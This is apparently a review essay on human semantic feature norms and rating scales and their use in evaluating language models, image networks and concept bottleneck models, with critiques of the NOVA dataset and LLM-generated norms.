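For their dataset NOVA (Norms Optimized Via AI), Suresh and colleagues wanted people to determine the set of features and language models to decide only which concepts have them. One reason is that a language model can list far more than a typical person knows, so its lists may not represent human knowledge. Language models also make things up.

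They chose 786 concrete concepts, including 565 common object names from an image collection called Ecoset, concepts from the McRae and Dutch norms, general terms such as *animal*, and specific ones such as *trout*. Fifty crowd workers listed about 25,000 features. Software merged features with nearly identical meanings, leaving about 20,000, and the researchers drew about 8,200 of these at random.

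To choose a model, they used the 10,545 pairs that people had judged. They kept the 6,122 on which every judge agreed and put the same questions to GPT-4o and seven open models. They scored each model with a measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of true pairs that the model labels true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs that it labels true. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 93% becomes about 1.5 and 7% becomes about −1.5. A model that can't distinguish true pairs from false ones gets a d′ of 0, however often it labels pairs true.

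GPT-4o did best when given two solved examples. Flan-T5 XXL, an older open model from Google, came next but labeled too many pairs true. The researchers combined the two cheaply by having Flan-T5 judge every pair and GPT-4o recheck only the pairs Flan-T5 labeled true. The combination did better than GPT-4o alone, with a d′ above 3.

They then ran this procedure on the whole matrix but kept the features that people had listed. Flan-T5 labeled 534,010 of 6,436,554 pairs "true", and GPT-4o rechecked those.

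| | Human lists only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Features per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Share of features true of only one concept | 78% | 5% |

Finally, they tested which matrix better matched people's sense of similarity. They built 1,424 triplets, each with a target and two options, one closer to the target in NOVA and the other closer in the human lists. For *accordion*, the closer option was *flute* in NOVA and *geyser* in the human lists. Thirty-one students chose the option more similar to the target. Their majority choice matched NOVA in 86.2% of the triplets and the human lists in the other 13.8%. FastText word embeddings matched the majority choice in 60.4%.

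This is strong evidence that NOVA improves on the lists it started from, but those lists were poor. At most about five people had described each concept, compared with 30 for McRae and CSLB, and the random draw then discarded more than half of the features. The resulting matrix was a weak baseline, placing an accordion nearer to a geyser than to a flute. The researchers also picked the triplets where the two matrices differed most, so 86.2% is not an estimate of how often NOVA would match people on ordinary comparisons. A test against the CSLB norms, or against the Dutch norms with their human judgements, would be more informative.

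### How many of the new labels are true?

Similarity tests can't answer this question for NOVA or for GPT-3's lists. If a model wrongly gave every musical instrument the same 50 features, the instruments would become more similar in the matrix, and people's choices might match the matrix even better.

The d′ score doesn't settle it either, because very different combinations of hit and false-alarm rates can give the same d′, and Suresh and colleagues don't report the two rates separately. In NOVA, about 8.5% of all cells are marked true. The table shows what share of those marked cells would be correct under three combinations that each give a d′ of 3, assuming the rates on the test pairs hold for the whole matrix.

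| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of "true" cells that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | about 90% |
| 3% | 87% | about 67% |
| 6.7% | 93% | about 24% |

The false-alarm rate matters so much because most of the roughly six million pairs are false. Each percentage point of false alarms adds about 60,000 wrong labels. With a d′ of 3, the labels NOVA adds could be excellent or mostly wrong. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may explain some of the increase, but they take the high d′ as a sign that people know many more features than earlier norms suggested.

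Flan-T5 gave 534,010 "true" answers, or 679 per concept. Adding the 20 or so features that people had listed for each concept gives 699, almost exactly the 700 reported for the finished matrix. These figures leave almost no answers that GPT-4o could have rejected, which is puzzling because it was used to catch Flan-T5's excess "true" answers. Either GPT-4o confirmed nearly everything, or one of the published figures comes from a different stage of the procedure.

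Another weakness is that the researchers left out the 40% or so of test pairs on which the judges disagreed, because a model would match at least one judge whatever it answered. That is a fair reason not to score them as simply right or wrong, but similar pairs make up a large part of the full matrix, perhaps more than two million cells. Nobody has measured how well the models do on these pairs, which are likely to include the harder questions.

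In defence of the method, much of that disagreement may be carelessness. If each judge pressed the wrong key one time in ten, five judges would fail to agree on 41% of pairs even if they all held the same opinions. The excluded pairs would then be no harder than the rest. The raw judgements could help show how much of the disagreement is real, because slips mostly produce four-to-one splits, while real disagreement produces more three-to-two splits. Researchers could also check whether a model sides with the majority on contested pairs about as often as an individual judge does.

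The people and the models weren't asked quite the same question, either. People were told to accept a feature that is sometimes true, such as "brown" for *dog*. The models were only asked whether the property was "true for" the concept. Oneata and colleagues asked about a "common trait", which is stricter than "sometimes true". One dataset could therefore list dogs as brown and the other not, without either being wrong.

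### Labels and networks that learned from the same text

When a language model supplies the feature labels, a network can score higher by sharing that model's mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o labels a harmless animal as dangerous because of how people write about it. Gemma was trained on similar text, so its vector for the animal may resemble those of dangerous things, and its probe is scored as correct for repeating the error. An image encoder trained only on photographs hasn't learned from that text, and when its probe correctly classifies the animal as harmless, the answer is scored as wrong.

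Chlapanis and colleagues prompted 21 language models to list ideas related to several hundred abstract words, then sorted the answers into broad types, such as the senses, emotion, social life and verbal association. Answers from different companies' models resembled one another more than they resembled people's. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and referred less often to emotion.

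Still, the results of Oneata and colleagues suggest that any advantage for text is small. On GPT-4o's labels, the image encoder SigLIP was about level with Gemma, and several image encoders beat DeBERTa. On a second test, using Binder's ratings from human participants, both text models beat every image encoder. If GPT-4o's labels favoured text, the text models should have done better against the image encoders on the first test than on the second, but they did worse. This isn't decisive, because the second test covered different qualities and only 155 concepts. GPT-4o has also learned from pictures, so its mistakes may not come from text alone.

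GPT-4o also wrote the sentences used to produce Gemma's and DeBERTa's vectors, but this seems to matter little, since the drop was small when GPT-4o had to avoid the known features.

Another kind of error would be harder to notice. A language model might label lemons as sweet because most fruit is sweet. With many such mistakes, the labels would follow categories too closely, and a probe that has only learned to recognise fruit would score better on them than on correct labels. Scores would rise for both text and image networks, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

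Researchers could test for both problems with existing data. Forbes and colleagues had people judge objects and features, many of which also come from the McRae norms. Researchers could score the same probes against the human labels and GPT-4o's labels for the shared object-feature pairs to see whether the choice of labeller changes the ranking of the networks or raises all the scores.

### Accepting a feature and volunteering it

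Even a perfectly accurate dense matrix would lose some of the information in the original norms, because it would record which features people would accept as true, not which ones come to mind first. In the original norms, most participants wrote that a turtle has a shell, and only one wrote that it is cold-blooded. A matrix of yes/no judgements marks both features as true and doesn't record this difference.

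A probe's labels should usually reflect whether people accept a feature as true of a concept. A probe for "has a long neck" should not be penalised for including the cello. A researcher who wants to know whether a network's concept of a turtle is organised like a person's also needs to know how many people listed each feature, since 700 equally weighted features don't show that the shell is more central than being smaller than a car. A dataset can keep both, with production frequencies in one table and judgements in another.

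Suresh and colleagues provide good evidence that a concept can include features people don't list. The students never saw the feature lists, yet their choices followed similarities that the lists had missed. If people use a feature to compare things, it is part of their knowledge of those things, whether or not they would write it down. The weak baseline limits this argument, but the accordion example is hard to explain otherwise.

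Language models show the same split between volunteering properties and accepting them, and theirs is large. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to list properties of abstract words freely, the mix of property types for each word correlated with people's at 0.37 at best, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. When the models instead rated words on 14 given scales, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models gave better ratings but did not get better at listing properties. The models tested included recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

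This favours NOVA's approach, in which people propose the features and models judge where they apply. However, the evidence on listing features comes from abstract words. For concrete objects, Hansen and Hebart found that even GPT-3 produced a mix of feature types close to that of the McRae norms, although the examples it was given came from those norms.

### Validating model-made norms

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance so far. It deals mainly with ratings, such as how familiar or concrete a word is, but most of it also applies to features. Its central advice is that researchers should publish model-made norms only if human data support the procedure that produced them, and should use these norms to supplement human data rather than replace it.

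Conde and colleagues recommend checking a model against newly collected human judgements, because it may have memorised any dataset that was online when it was trained. They would compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, since no model can be expected to match noisy data perfectly. They also advise looking for systematic errors that a good overall correlation can hide, such as GPT-4 rating opposites as too similar. Finally, they suggest asking whether a model is suited to the question at all, and give taste and smell as doubtful cases. One such case is "tastes good", the feature whose count rose most in the published examples from McRae×THINGS.

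Researchers should send each question to the model separately, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and record the exact model version. A newer or more expensive model isn't always better. Conde and colleagues got worse ratings from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o.

Models can meet this standard for some ratings. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* describes familiarity ratings that GPT-4o gave to more than 400,000 words and phrases. Their correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.66 to 0.87, about the same as those between human datasets. Small errors do little harm in familiarity ratings, which are a matter of degree, but feature labels are yes or no. When nearly all the correct labels are no, even a low rate of false yeses can produce more false yeses than true ones.

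NOVA met the more important of these standards, because its researchers collected new human judgements before trusting any model. McRae×THINGS relied on old norms that the model may have seen. Neither paper reports the share of newly added features that people would accept, which is the figure users of the labels most need. At NOVA's rate of pay, collecting five human judgements on each of 1,000 randomly chosen additions would cost about $64 and give an estimate of that share to within about three percentage points.

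## Do ratings on fixed scales make a better vocabulary?

Rating norms avoid missing features by having people score every word on the same scales. Nobody has to think of a feature unprompted, so every word has a score on every scale, and a low score means that people considered the question and answered "not much". The drawback is that the researchers, not the participants, choose the scales.

Several of the studies already described used one such dataset, the ratings that Binder and colleagues published in 2016 in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*. They wanted each scale to match a kind of experience handled by a distinguishable brain system, which gave them 65 attributes in 14 domains, from vision, touch and hearing to time, causes, social life and emotion. They left out features such as wings and beaks because no brain system is dedicated to them. Some scales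 match the brain more loosely. For example, six cover basic emotions, although brain studies have not tied individual emotions to individual regions.

In each session, a crowd worker rated one word from 0 to 6 on every attribute. A sentence showed which meaning of the word was intended. Some questions made almost no sense, such as whether a shoe is an event with a predictable duration. Workers could answer "not applicable", which counted as 0. About 29 people rated each of the 535 words, which include *used* twice, as a verb and as an adjective. The table shows some of the average ratings for *dog* and *love*, taken from *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021).

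| Scale, 0 to 6 | *dog* | *love* |
|---|---|---|
| Vision (easy to see) | 5.35 | 0.79 |
| Bright | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Cognition (a form of mental activity) | 0.35 | 4.52 |
| Benefit | 3.58 | 4.93 |
| Harm | 2.81 | 1.76 |
| Pleasant | 3.94 | 5.48 |
| Unpleasant | 0.71 | 0.52 |

A feature list for *dog* would instead contain statements such as "has fur", "has four legs" and "barks". The ratings clearly separate a dog from love, but these seven would fit a horse about as well. *Turtle* is also one of the rated words, but none of the 65 scales is about having a shell.

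Two datasets cover far more words with far fewer scales. In *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (2019), Lynott, Connell and colleagues had people rate how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, or sensations inside the body. The Glasgow norms, also from 2019, mostly cover qualities that don't belong to one sense, such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to picture a thing is.

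| | McRae (lists) | Binder | Lancaster | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 541 | 535 | 39,707 | 5,553 |
| Features or scales | about 2,500 | 65 | 11 | 9 |
| Participants | about 725 | 1,743 | 3,500 | 829 |
| People per word | 30 | about 29 | about 28 | about 33 |

The Lancaster figure in the last row follows from the 12.3 million individual ratings that *Sensorimotor distance* reports for the dataset.

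### What word embeddings recover

Akira Utsumi mapped word embeddings onto Binder's ratings in 2018 and 2020. Chersoni and colleagues repeated this with more networks, using eight sets of ordinary embeddings plus ELMo and BERT. For each word, they trained a partial least squares map on all the other words and used it to predict that word's 65 ratings.

Averaged across scales, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.69 for GloVe, 0.77 for BERT and about zero for random vectors. Grammar-based word2vec did as well as BERT. The best-predicted domains were cognition, causes, social life and taste, although taste has only one scale. Space and time were among the hardest to predict, and most of the senses were predicted less well than the top domains. Chersoni and colleagues report that Utsumi's results were consistent with theirs. Both attribute the pattern to the models learning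 from text alone, since people learn abstract words largely through language and concrete words also through the senses.

That explanation doesn't fit every scale. Colour, shape and visible motion were among the best-predicted visual scales, and loudness, music and speech were also predicted very well. Predictions for number were worse than those for the better spatial scales, though one might expect text to be a good source of information about number.

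Rows of ratings are also much easier to predict than rows of listed features. BERT's predicted row was closest to the correct word's real row for 30% of words, and GloVe's for 18%. Făgărășan and colleagues got 3% on the same test with the McRae norms. A row of 65 filled cells is an easier target than one of 2,526 cells that are nearly all empty. Binder's words also range from *apricot* to *fate*, so many of the wrong answers are very unlike the right one.

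Much of the remaining error may come from the ratings. In *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023) translated Binder's words and questions, replacing *banjo* with *erhu*, a Chinese string instrument, and had fifteen people rate each word. Averaged across scales, the Chinese and English ratings correlated at 0.59, so part of each dataset is noise or reflects differences between the two languages and groups of raters. The best predictions from Chinese word embeddings reached 0.49. Cognition was again the best-predicted domain, and space and time were again among the worst.

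Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings of Mandarin words on the 11 Lancaster scales. Representations learned from text predicted these ratings with a mean correlation of 0.62. The ratings also correlated at 0.62 with an earlier set of Mandarin ratings, on the words the two sets share. The two comparisons cover different words, but they suggest that predictions from text can match one group's ratings about as closely as another group's ratings do.

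### What language models recover

The layer-by-layer study by Tikhomirova and Wulff covers much newer networks. Five of its ten models are encoders like BERT, which process a whole sentence in both directions, and five are decoders, which process text from left to right, as chatbots do. The largest has 32 billion parameters. The 58 measures cover 9,966 words, but only about half of the measures are ratings. The others include word counts and response times.

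The main finding about the measures is that a word's frequency is easiest to read from early layers, while its pleasantness, concreteness and links to the senses are easiest to read from deeper ones. All ten models roughly share this order, with correlations above 0.30 between every pair and above 0.70 between some models of the same type. The order also fits Derby and colleagues' finding that listed features are easiest to read near the end of GPT-2. The peaks are broad, though. When the vectors come from words in sentences, a measure keeps 80 to 90% of its best score through much of the network. The study does not show whether models encode more about emotion than about taste.

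Two other studies compared those kinds of knowledge by prompting models for ratings. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave eight models the questions that people had answered for seven Glasgow scales and the six Lancaster senses. The models included GPT-4o and several open ones with 3 to 11 billion parameters. The models agreed with people clearly better on the Glasgow scales, and GPT-4o did best on both sets. Models that could process pictures were no better than the others on vision.

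Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, the wording of the prompt. In one of their examples, people rated *lemon* 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, rated it 0.01. The prompt asked to what extent "you" experience the thing by tasting, and the literal answer for a language model is "not at all". The Glasgow questions don't have this problem, because they ask how exciting or concrete a word is. In Oneata and colleagues' study, probes of a smaller Gemma model could detect sweetness, so Gemma 2 probably has some information about how lemons taste.

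Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. When their models responded that they had no body, the researchers changed "you" to "human beings". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0, on seven Glasgow scales and all 11 Lancaster scales. For the Lancaster scales, they used 4,442 words that appear in both norms.

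They also accounted for people disagreeing more on some scales than others. For each scale and model, they checked whether the model's ratings were less similar to a person's than two people's ratings were to each other. The table counts the cases where they found no evidence of this.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 non-sensory (Glasgow) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| 6 senses (Lancaster) | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
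| 5 body parts (Lancaster) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

So the gap remained after the wording changed. The test was also more lenient on the Lancaster scales, because it compared only 105 to 196 pairs of people there, against 22,730 for Glasgow, and a difference is harder to establish with fewer pairs. But only GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, had any success on the senses and body parts, so it is less likely that there is a fixed limit on what models can learn without a body. The GPT ratings date from mid-2023, and today's models are far stronger.

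The motor result also depends on the question. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things through the hand and arm correlated with human ratings at 0.66. In another set of norms, its ratings for grasping correlated at 0.88. The two sets also used different words, but GPT-4 was evidently good at predicting which things people can hold.

Xu, Peng and colleagues argue that training on pictures helps. GPT-4, which was trained on pictures as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that human ratings tie most closely to vision. The strength of a scale's tie to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. Those figures come from only 18 scales, and the newer models differ from the older ones in much more than pictures. GPT-3.5 also had little room to improve on some non-visual scales, such as pleasantness,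 where its ratings already correlated with people's at 0.90. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4. Conde, González and colleagues found no advantage from training on pictures either, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

### Listing compared with rating

Ratings clearly provide better coverage. The Lancaster norms include more than 70 times as many words as the McRae norms, and a probe trained on them has thousands of graded examples instead of five positive ones. That removes most of the overfitting problem and lets researchers test verbs and adjectives as well as nouns.

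The more scales there are, the more of people's time it takes to add a word. Adding one to Binder's dataset takes about 1,950 answers, because 29 people answer 68 questions each. (Heat and cold have separate questions, as do two other pairs.) At four seconds an answer, that is over two hours. Having thirty people list features for two minutes each takes one hour in total, but somebody then has to edit the lists. The Lancaster norms have only 11 scales, so a word takes about 20 minutes and needs hardly any editing.

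Ratings also give abstract words a usable description. In Binder's data, 57 of the 65 scales distinguish abstract nouns from concrete ones, and the closest words to *advice* are *apology*, *speech* and *agreement*. But the descriptions can lack detail. When Binder and colleagues used software to sort the words into 28 groups, *hierarchy*, *paradox*, *verb* and *patent* ended up together, apparently because none of them has much to do with the senses, emotion or other people.

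Scales are short and easy to read, which helps researchers explain what a classifier has learned. Chersoni and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise groups of words, then mapped the embeddings onto Binder's scales to see which scales mattered. For animate nouns, the top scales were face, body, human, speech and the movement of living things. For cooking verbs, taste came first, followed by temperature and smell. The results were less obvious for verbs like *break*, which work both in "the man broke the vase" and "the vase broke". The top scales for these verbs were slow, complexity, temperature, upper limb and short. Many of them, such as *warm* and *cool*, do concern temperature, but a mapping onto fixed scales has to describe a grammatical pattern in terms of the senses and the body, even if the classifier relies on something else.

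Binder's 65 scales also overlap. Sixteen underlying factors account for 81% of the variation in them, and raters treated *pleasant* and *happy* as nearly the same question. Successfully probing a network for both therefore doesn't provide two separate pieces of evidence about it.

The lists make more specific distinctions than the ratings do. In Binder's ratings, the ten words closest to *bee* start with *mosquito*, *mouse*, *snake*, *hawk* and *cheetah*, and end with *ant*. The ratings also put edible plants in the same group as manufactured foods, and furniture in the same group as tools. The temperature score is the higher of the ratings for hot and cold, so ice and hot tea could get the same score.

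A combination of scales can sometimes replace a missing feature. No scale covers carrying people, but *camel* and *horse* still formed their own pair among the animals, with higher ratings than the others for leg movements and for benefit to people. This works only if some combination of scales happens to single out the right things, and no combination obviously picks out things with a shell.

For some purposes, that loss of detail doesn't matter. Binder and colleagues cite a study by Paul Hoffman and Matthew Lambon Ralph in which ratings of 160 objects on eight scales predicted people's word-processing speed better than the McRae lists did. Speed may depend on only a few general qualities. Testing whether a network encodes the fact that turtles have shells still requires the lists.

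### What the two say about the senses

Feature lists and ratings both show that networks trained only on text learn a good deal about how things look, sound and taste. Their results seem to conflict on which parts are hard to learn, often because the two methods measure different things.

The colour features "is white" and "is yellow" were among the hardest listed features to read from word embeddings, yet colour was one of the best-predicted visual scales in Binder's data. The scale measures whether a thing has a characteristic colour, not which colour it is. A network could learn from text that lemons and tomatoes both have a characteristic colour and still confuse yellow with red. The ratings would not reveal this mistake, since the closest words to *blue* in Binder's data are *green* and *yellow*.

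Taste, by contrast, was among the easiest kinds of listed feature to predict, and Binder's taste scale was also easy to predict, but text predicted taste and smell less well than sight and hearing on the Mandarin version of the Lancaster scales. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste. In the Mandarin norms, the average taste rating is 0.51 out of 5, and taste is the strongest dimension for only 70 of the 3,000 words. The study scored its predictions by rank, so the order of words such as *law* and *Tuesday* on taste counts as much as the order of foods. Conde, González and colleagues saw the same effect in English. For taste and smell, their models agreed with people considerably better on a measure that gives more weight to high ratings. Probing for "tastes sweet" is easier because most of the task is recognising food.

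Results for movement are similarly split. Visible motion, such as swimming or flying, was easy to decode both as a listed feature and as one of Binder's scales, while the Lancaster body-part scales were the hardest for most models. Those scales measure how people use their own legs, hands and torso when they interact with a thing. Feature lists contain little of this, because people describing a door rarely mention their arm. A model can therefore score well on motion in a feature list and poorly on the body-part scales, and the gap in knowledge of bodily action would have been hard to find with lists alone.

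## Can the norms supply the attributes of a concept bottleneck model?

So far the lists and ratings have been used to examine networks after training. A concept bottleneck model builds such a vocabulary into the network. It first predicts a fixed set of named attributes from its input, such as a picture, and then predicts the class from those attributes alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named these models and gave a simple way to turn an ordinary network into one. They give one layer one unit per attribute, and during training they penalise the difference between each unit's output and its attribute's label.

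The main benefit is that people can correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray can change the bone spur score, and the model then recalculates how severe the arthritis is. This is much harder with a probe, because knowing which direction predicts an attribute isn't enough to change that attribute alone.

A concept-feature matrix already has the form of an attribute table, but a bottleneck model depends on its labels more heavily than a probing study does. A wrong label distorts the score for one feature in a probing study, but in a bottleneck model it can cause a wrong classification even when a person gives the correct value for the attribute.

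### Correcting a zebra

Take three animals and three attributes:

| | Stripes | Hooves | Eats meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | no |
| Tiger | yes | no | yes |
| Horse | no | yes | no |

Suppose the model gets a photograph of a zebra in tall grass and predicts stripes with a probability of 0.9, hooves with 0.2 and meat-eating with 0.7. A simple way to choose the animal is to multiply together the probabilities that each attribute matches the animal's row:

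$$\text{score}(y) = \prod_i p_i^{\,a_{yi}}\,(1-p_i)^{1-a_{yi}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of attribute $i$, and $a_{yi}$ is 1 if animal $y$ has that attribute in the table and 0 if it doesn't. The tiger scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, the zebra 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and the horse 0.006, so the model predicts "tiger".

Someone who realises that the grass is hiding the hooves sets the hooves attribute to 1. The tiger's score falls to 0, the zebra's rises to 0.9 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the horse's rises to 0.03. The model now predicts "zebra", although its estimated chance of meat-eating is still 0.7.

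Suppose too few people mentioned hooves when they described zebras, so the table has a blank that the model treats as "no". The same correction then gives both the zebra and the tiger a score of 0, and the horse wins with 0.03. The model's answer is wrong even though the person was right about the hooves and the model was right about the stripes.

Treating every blank as "unknown" doesn't solve the problem. If an unknown attribute counts as a match with probability 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.315 for the tiger, 0.25 for the horse and 0.225 for the zebra. The tiger scores highest because the table no longer rules out a tiger with hooves. Building a bottleneck model requires knowing which blanks mean "no", and the norms don't record that.

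Koh and colleagues train the second step instead of multiplying. Their bird model uses a logistic regression for this step, so hooves would lower the zebra's score without ruling the zebra out. But if every zebra in the training data is labeled "no hooves", the regression learns the same mistake.

### Where the attribute tables came from

Classifying through attributes is older than the term "concept bottleneck model" and was first used mainly for zero-shot learning, which means recognising a class without any training examples of it. Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues applied it to brain scans in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009). Nine people thought about 60 concrete nouns, such as *bear* and *truck*, while being scanned. Crowd workers separately answered 218 questions about each noun, including "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers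 trained a regression to predict these answers from a scan, then chose the word whose answers from the crowd workers were closest to the predicted ones.

Each test left out two words, and the method had to choose which of the two a scan belonged to. With the human answers, it was right 80.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. With words described by how often each one appears near 5,000 common words in text, accuracy was 69.7%. The human answers helped considerably on this test, but their advantage was small on a much harder one with 941 possible words. The correct word came first in 26 of 540 attempts with the human answers and in 22 with the text counts, where chance would give less than one.

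Palatucci and colleagues also worked out how accurate the attributes have to be. A prediction leads to the wrong class if some other class's row is closer to it than the right one. If a randomly chosen class has a probability $R$ of being closer, then the probability that at least one of $n$ classes is closer is

$$1-(1-R)^n$$

With $R$ at 1%, the formula gives 39% for 49 other classes and 99.6% for 540 others, as in the full McRae norms. It treats the classes as independent draws, which real animals and tools are not. Attribute predictions good enough to choose among 50 animals can be useless for choosing among several hundred objects.

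*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) introduced Animals with Attributes, a dataset of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) distributes the dataset on a page titled *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), which lists 30,475 pictures and 85 numerical attribute values for each kind of animal. ISTA (2017) released a replacement with 37,322 freely licensed pictures of the same 50 kinds.

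Both versions use a table from psychology, which ISTA credits to a 1991 paper by Daniel Osherson's group and a 2006 paper by Charles Kemp and colleagues. The 1991 paper, *Default Probability*, used undergraduates' reasoning about mammals to test a theory of how people estimate probabilities when they have no frequencies to rely on. Osherson's team collected most of the animal ratings, according to a note that the University of Washington hosts with Kemp's data.

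Lampert and colleagues describe the table as showing how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. It is closer to Binder's ratings than to the McRae or CSLB lists because every animal has a value for every attribute. The 218 questions about nouns likewise have an answer for every noun. Both early successes used human judgements, but neither used a table with many ambiguous blanks.

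The accuracy figures depend on which animals are treated as unseen. On the 2017 pictures, a method by Lampert and colleagues correctly classified animals it had no training pictures of 58.7% of the time under the original division into seen and unseen animals, but 46.1% under the division that ISTA now recommends. Another method's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 54.1%. The network that turned the pictures into vectors had been trained on a large labelled collection that included some of the "unseen" animals in the original division. Some of the drop may come from the new set of unseen animals being harder to classify, but a network already trained on an animal can also get its attributes right without finding them in the picture.

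### Turning McRae features into visual attributes

In *Models of Semantic Representation with Visual Attributes*, Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata (2013) give the clearest example of adapting a feature norm for pictures. They found about 688,000 ImageNet pictures covering 516 of the 541 McRae concepts. They then kept the visual features, such as "is purple" for an eggplant, and dropped the rest, such as "a vegetable". This left 673 features, roughly a quarter of the McRae total.

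Two of the researchers went through the concepts one category at a time, looking at up to 100 pictures of each and deciding which attributes applied. They merged synonyms such as "has a pit" and "has a stone", and added attributes that McRae's participants hadn't mentioned, such as a car's lights and bumper. They also removed mistakes. Eight of McRae's participants had written that a catfish has scales, which it doesn't, and eight was enough to pass the cutoff of five. The finished set has 412 attributes.

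The original norms are too incomplete for this purpose, supplying only about a quarter of the visual attributes that two careful people judged true while looking at the pictures. In the revised table, a concept had 19 attributes on average, and about 14.5 of them were missing from its McRae entry even though participants had listed them for other concepts. For example, the norms list pulp for oranges but not for lemons. The researchers also discarded an average of two McRae attributes per concept.

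If someone built a bottleneck model on the unrevised norms, most of its incorrect "no" labels would be of the kind that caused the zebra to be classified as a horse. Nobody appears to have measured how much the revision would improve classification. Silberer and colleagues aimed instead to model word meaning. They combined predicted attributes with information from text, and the result matched people's word associations better than text alone or representations based on the original norms.

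Some true attributes aren't visible. A plum has a pit, but most photographs show only the outside of the fruit. Silberer and colleagues kept such attributes in the table with a "no evidence" tag but didn't train classifiers for them. They trained 350 classifiers for the 412 attributes, which left about 15% without one, even though the set was already restricted to visual features.

A network may still predict an invisible attribute well. In the probing study by Oneata and colleagues, image encoders did well on "tastes sweet", most likely by recognising food. A bottleneck model that did this would reverse the intended order, first recognising the kind of thing and then predicting an attribute that goes with it. "This is a strawberry because it tastes sweet" would then be a false account of how the model reached its answer. An invisible attribute can still be useful for corrections, because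 someone who has eaten the fruit can supply its taste, and the model can use that answer whatever the picture shows.

### Training a network on features

Feature norms can also shape a network without serving as a bottleneck. Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Categories vs Semantic Features*, trained two copies of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on 330,000 pictures of 86 kinds of object. One learned to name the object's category, and the other learned to produce all the features that the Dutch norms from Leuven list for the object. The network that learned features represented the pictures in a way that better matched people's sense of similarity, and it better predicted which two of three objects people would judge most alike.

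The researchers take this as support for the theory that the human visual system produces general-purpose descriptions of objects and doesn't just sort them into categories. For someone choosing attributes, it is encouraging evidence that human features carry useful information that category names lack. The Leuven norms test this idea better than the McRae norms would have, because the Leuven raters checked features against concepts within each broad domain.

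However, the features may help simply because they encode which categories are similar. With category labels alone, a robin is no more like a sparrow than it is like a truck. Feature lists give the robin and the sparrow many of the same target outputs, which pushes the network to represent them similarly. Any labels with the same pattern of overlap might do that, even if they didn't name real features.

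*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible. Networks trained to sort pictures into just eight broad classes matched human similarity judgements better than a network trained on fine-grained categories, for every type of object in the THINGS dataset. A network can't learn from eight classes that a robin has a beak, so it can come closer to human similarity judgements without learning individual features. A fair control for the feature-trained network would be a copy trained on arbitrary codes that overlap in the same way as the feature lists.

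### Why bottleneck models seldom use the norms directly

Few if any concept bottleneck models take their attributes straight from the McRae or CSLB norms, partly because the norms rarely cover the classes the models have to distinguish. Koh and colleagues tested their models on grading arthritis in knee x-rays and distinguishing 200 bird species. The norms describe things at the level of *robin*, *chair* and *turtle*, and participants had no reason to mention the details that separate a black-billed cuckoo from its relatives. Birdwatchers and radiologists already have better-suited vocabularies for such details.

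Another reason is that most listed features belong to very few concepts. An attribute that only one class has is little more than another name for that class. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the 312 attributes in their bird dataset, the ones that at least ten species have. A similar rule would remove most of the McRae features.

Sharing attributes across classes makes a bottleneck model less dependent on backgrounds, as an experiment by Koh and colleagues shows. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. An ordinary network had learned to rely on the background, and its error rate was 62.7%, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. An attribute such as black wings appears in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background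 is a poor guide to it. The background would be a good guide to an attribute that belonged to a single class, because the two would always appear together in training.

Taxonomic features such as "is a bird" are the easiest for a network to predict, and a bottleneck model that included them would probably rely on them heavily, but they explain little. Knowing that the thing is a bird tells a person almost nothing about why the model answered "robin".

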